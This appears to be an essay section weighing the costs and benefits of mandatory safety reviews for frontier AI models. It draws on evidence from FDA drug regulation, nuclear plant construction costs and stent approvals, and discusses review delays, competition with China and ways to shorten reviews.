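Even rules that treat large and small companies fairly can keep a useful model from people who need it. A regulator can err by approving something dangerous or by delaying or rejecting something good. Teaching notes from Stanford University illustrate this with two overlapping curves of test results, one for bad drugs and one for good ones. Moving the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other, so only a better test can reduce both.

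A bad approval is much easier to notice than a bad delay. Patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, while someone who dies waiting for a good drug may never learn that it existed. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to delay. Other large institutions may behave similarly. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that drugs introduced in 1960–62 initially made up 14% of sales in their categories outside American hospitals but only 5.6% inside them. Four years after the drugs came out, the hospitals had nearly caught up. Peltzman suggested that hospitals may have feared the publicity that follows a mistake affecting many patients, or that their committees may have been slow.

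A visible disaster can also produce a rule that has little to do with it. In the early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused several thousand birth defects in Europe, and the alarm helped pass the American drug law of 1962. The law's main new requirement was proof that a drug works. But as Henninger points out in *Drug Lag*, the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under its existing safety rules.

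### New drugs after 1962

From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year. The average fell to 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many new drugs the 1962 law had prevented, Peltzman built a model that predicted their number from the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The model fitted the years before 1962 well. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the years afterwards, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

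To find out whether the missing drugs would have been useful, Peltzman examined hospital purchases, state lists of approved medicines and the American Medical Association's reviews. He concluded that the law had cut good and bad drugs alike. The reviews fit this conclusion least well, since the association raised doubts about 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Even so, Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all their spending on medicines.

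Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had attributed to the law everything his model couldn't explain. Chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. They used Britain for comparison because it faced the same scientific problems but didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug (5.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.1). Their fuller calculations found that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total rise.

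That estimate is more believable than Peltzman's and still implies a large effect. It may be too low, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and had to take American rules into account. But it uses data from just two countries, with only two years of British data from before the change.

Critics of licensing can apply these results to AI only indirectly. Peltzman and Grabowski's team measured the effect of making companies prove that a drug works, and nobody proposes making AI companies prove that a chatbot is useful. The safety tests that Amodei wants are closer to the system before 1962, when the FDA reviewed only safety and had a deadline for objecting. Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year under that system. That is encouraging for a narrow safety review of AI, provided its tests work about as well as drug safety tests did. Peltzman's 1973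 paper also left unusually harmful drugs to separate work, whereas rare disasters are the main reason for regulating frontier models.

### The dispute over faster reviews

From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

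One drug could reverse that result. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Epidemiological estimates, which an FDA official disputed, suggest that it killed at least 38,000 Americans. If each of them lost 16 years of life, the total loss is about 600,000 years, nearly twice the highest estimate of the years of life gained from faster reviews. Nobody knows whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx. Still, the example shows that one rare mistake can outweigh the benefits of years of good decisions, which is an even greater concern with AI.

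Deadlines may also make reviews worse, though this is not well established. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, found with two colleagues that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems, as Harvard News Office (2008) reported. The FDA found mistakes in the data. After correcting them, Carpenter still found severe problems with 15% of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, criticised a 2012 follow-up study for data errors and for ignoring other obvious explanations.

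Delay can create safety risks too. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to untested ones that the FDA doesn't control. Similarly, a hospital or software company that can't get a new AI model in time might download an untested one. Mulligan also estimates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits.

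### Nuclear construction costs

People who warn that safety rules can make a useful technology unaffordable most often cite nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants with the same standard reactor design, where builders should have benefited most from practice.

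The team then divided the cost of one common reactor design into 61 parts. From 1976 to 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase in cost. New safety rules added to these indirect costs, but so did poor planning and low morale, so the 72% is not the share that regulation caused. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, an increase that Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute "only in part to safety regulations".

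Advocates still disagree about how large that part was. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames the rules. McMahon's *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West* reports on an MIT study that found design and construction management mattered much more. Plants built in South Korea and China, and by Koreans in the United Arab Emirates, cost $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt, compared with more than $8,000 in the West. None of this measures how many accidents the rules prevented, so it can't show whether the rules were worth the expense.

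Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, links part of the increase to design changes that the regulator ordered after construction had begun. Retesting a model is much cheaper than rebuilding a concrete wall, but a new rule about training data could force a company to repeat a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars. An AI regulator should therefore settle its requirements before training starts, as the FAA does before an aircraft company produces its evidence, and reserve late changes for serious new dangers.

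### What a 30-day review would cost

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and must wait 30 days for a safety review, the longest the June executive order allows. The review would use up about a sixth of the company's lead.

The cost to the public depends on how long the review takes, how many models the regulator holds back afterwards, and how much people gain from having a model earlier:

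cost per model = monthly value of access × (review time + share held back × extra delay).

The table assumes that each model the regulator holds back is harmless and waits another six months. Each of the two values for a month's access is the gain from using the new model instead of the previous one. All the figures are invented.

| Review | Share held back | Average delay | Cost at $500 million a month | Cost at $2 billion a month |
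|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 1.0 month | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 1 month | 10% | 1.6 months | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 3 months | 10% | 3.6 months | $1.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 3 months | 30% | 4.8 months | $2.4 billion | $9.6 billion |

A developer whose model waits seven months loses its whole lead, even if the average delay is only 1.6 months. Mistaken holds can therefore damage a company more than the review itself. Deciding whether the delay is worthwhile would require weighing these losses against the harm prevented, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

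The effect of a review also depends on whether the developer can keep working during it. If five models in a row each wait 30 days for release while the developer works on the next one, customers get each model 30 days late. If the developer has to stop work during each review, the delays add up to 150 days by the fifth model. A rule that requires approval before training or internal use can therefore slow progress much more than one that covers only public release, though it also catches dangers that a release rule would miss.

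Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation but calls short delays for safety testing "a reasonable compromise". Lorica is more doubtful about proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model in its own research. Such a rule would be more burdensome, and public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to the company's research tools.

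A short delay usually sets medical research back by less than the length of the delay suggests. If a new model would make a laboratory 10% more productive, waiting 30 days for it means losing about three days' work. If the model would double the laboratory's output, the loss is 30 days' work. Either loss could matter a great deal during an epidemic, when a regulator should let vaccine researchers use the model early.

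A delay can help cyber defence if banks and software maintainers can use the model during the review, because they get a month to fix flaws before the public gets the same tool. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Mythos Preview. If the review keeps the model from everyone, defenders lose a month in which attackers may be using a rival model. The losses in the table are for a review during which nobody has access, so early access for defenders would reduce them.

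### Amodei's case for faster drug approval

Amodei asks for an FAA-style gate on AI models, but in the same essay he also asks for looser rules on some of the things AI will help to create. He develops the example of medicine, writing that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He expects AI to produce many more candidates, including treatments for diseases that have none, and thinks that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system".

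Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies could test it on fewer animal species. It might choose the dose, or use existing data to build a comparison group so that a trial needs fewer patients. Regulators might also accept more surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the result patients care about, such as tumour size in place of survival. He also wants more radical routes to fast approval for treatments that work unusually well.

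He gives two reasons for treating models and drugs differently. AI models create new dangers very quickly, and regulators have no experience with them. Drug regulators have long experience, but they designed their procedures for a slower flow of products, many of which turned out not to work. He therefore worries more about missing dangers when regulators assess AI itself, and more about delaying benefits when they assess its products.

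A better reason to regulate models more strictly than drugs is that a dangerous model could harm millions of people who never used it, and nobody can recall published weights. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it. The lengths of the delays also support Amodei's priorities. A 30-day review of a model might set a laboratory back a few days, while a reform that took a year off drug approval would bring a good drug to patients a year sooner.

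Amodei's claim that AI will make drugs safer is weaker, because it is a prediction. A small trial can show that a drug with a large effect works, but finding a rare side effect still takes many patients. The arithmetic is the same as for rare model failures, so ruling out a reaction that affects one person in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients, however well the drug works. AI simulations could reduce that number only if regulators had good evidence that the simulations predict rare harm. Amodei accepts that the methods should work before regulators adopt them. His warning against "excessive skepticism" is harder to apply, because nobody can know how much scepticism is excessive before seeing the results.

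His two proposals also conflict over biological abilities. The models most useful for designing medicines may also be the most useful for designing weapons, so strict limits on those abilities could slow the research that he wants drug regulators to speed up. Giving vetted laboratories access to these models would ease the conflict. Anthropic has an interest in both proposals, and would gain customers if drug companies had more reason to use AI, which is a reason to ask for separate evidence for each proposal. The evidence for reforming drug approval includes decades of work by people with no stake in AI.

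### Competition with China

Even supporters of regulation have reason to take seriously Sacks's point that China's models would not have to wait for approval. Amodei thinks the American lead is extremely important and writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The present lead looks much shorter than three years. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate for open models was a few months at most, and China's Kimi K3 has since come close to the American frontier. If the lead is three months, a 30-day review uses up a third of it. A much longer review could let Chinese companies win customers abroad with a better model, and customers who have built their software around it may not switch back.

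But delaying a model's sale need not delay the development of the next one. While officials review the finished model, its developer can train its successor and, under most of the proposals, use the finished model internally. The armed forces could also get access before the public does. Holding a model back also has one competitive advantage, because foreign developers can't distil it without access. The competitive argument is much stronger against rules that stop training or internal research.

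Computing power gives the United States another advantage. Amodei says export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment have contributed greatly to the American lead, and he wants the United States and its allies to tighten them. A Chinese company that can't buy enough chips gains little from an extra month. Kimi K3 is evidence that efficient methods can partly make up for a shortage, so chip controls don't guarantee a long lead. Strong security rules would protect the lead more directly, since the theft of a model could erase it quickly.

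China may also require tests for its own models. American and Chinese leaders discussed guardrails for AI in 2026, and China plans to set AI safety standards. If both countries required similar tests of similar length, neither would fall behind the other because of testing. It would be unwise to rely on this yet, because the talks aren't binding and China's standards could be looser or address different dangers. Amodei instead proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible testing rules, which other countries could join later. Congress could meanwhile apply American tests to any sufficiently capable model sold in the United States, wherever it was made, though it couldn't stop people from downloading foreign weights.

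### Whether testing builds trust

Supporters of regulation often reply that safety rules speed up adoption, because people use a product more when they trust it. American airlines believed this in the 1920s. Some of the best evidence from another industry concerns stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open.

The EU used to require less proof than the United States that a stent worked. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared sales from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets were available in Europe ten months sooner.

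Some stents were on sale in Europe while they went through American trials, so Grennan and Town could see how doctors responded to the extra testing. European doctors used these stents more, and less erratically, as the trials went on. Stents without American trials showed neither change. Grennan and Town's model implies that the European market would have shrunk significantly with no testing at all. It also implies that the best policy would have added at least 16 or 17 months to the European trials, and that the American rules were therefore about right.

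So testing can increase demand enough to justify a long delay. But every stent in the study already had European approval, so doctors were responding to new information from large trials rather than to a certificate alone. AI tests would build trust in the same way only if they gave hospitals and banks reliable information about how a model performs, and a biological-weapons test gives a hospital almost no information about whether a model reads scans correctly. Grennan and Town also had no data on markets without safety rules, and they warned on an LSE blog against carelessly applying their results to other products.

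Trust built on weak tests may not last. The share of new US drugs supported by at least two main trials fell from 80.6% in 1995–97 to 52.8% in 2015–17. A Harvard researcher warned in Lincoln Daily News that this could erode the "FDA approved" brand, though the warning was not based on a measurement of public trust. If an AI agency approved a model shortly before a disaster, people could come to distrust every other model it had approved.

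### Ways to reduce the delay

A fixed review period is the simplest protection against endless waiting. The FDA's experience suggests that reviewers who run short of time may make worse decisions just before the deadline. A single extension of, say, 15 days, with a published reason, would relieve some of that pressure. Fees could pay for more reviewers. By 2008, fees covered about half of the FDA's $680 million budget for new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. An AI agency should collect its fees whether or not it approves a model.

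Testing a model during training shortens the wait before release without dropping any tests. If a full review takes 60 days and evaluators can do 40 days' work on earlier versions, the company waits only 20 days after training ends. Some of the work will need repeating, because the last stages of training can change what a model can do. The evaluators also need secure access to the unfinished model, which creates another opportunity for someone to steal it.

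Provisional approval lets some people use a model while tests continue. A regulator could start with hospitals and cyber defenders, require the developer to keep records, and widen access as the evidence improves. Grennan and Town estimate that replacing some of the testing before sale with monitoring afterwards could raise the total benefit from stents by 15–18%, but only if doctors learned as much from monitoring as from trials and the monitoring added no cost. Provisional approval suits models that stay on the developer's servers, but not published weights or dangers so severe that even one incident would be unacceptable.

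A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. It won't shorten any review, but it prevents a bad rule from lasting for decades by default. If the date is too close, companies may simply wait for the rule to expire. A useful rule could also lapse because Congress was busy with something else. Five years might be reasonable for the law, and a few weeks for an order to hold back a single model. Before legislators vote on renewal, the agency should have to publish how long its reviews took, how many of the models it held back later proved harmless, and how many of those it let through proved dangerous.
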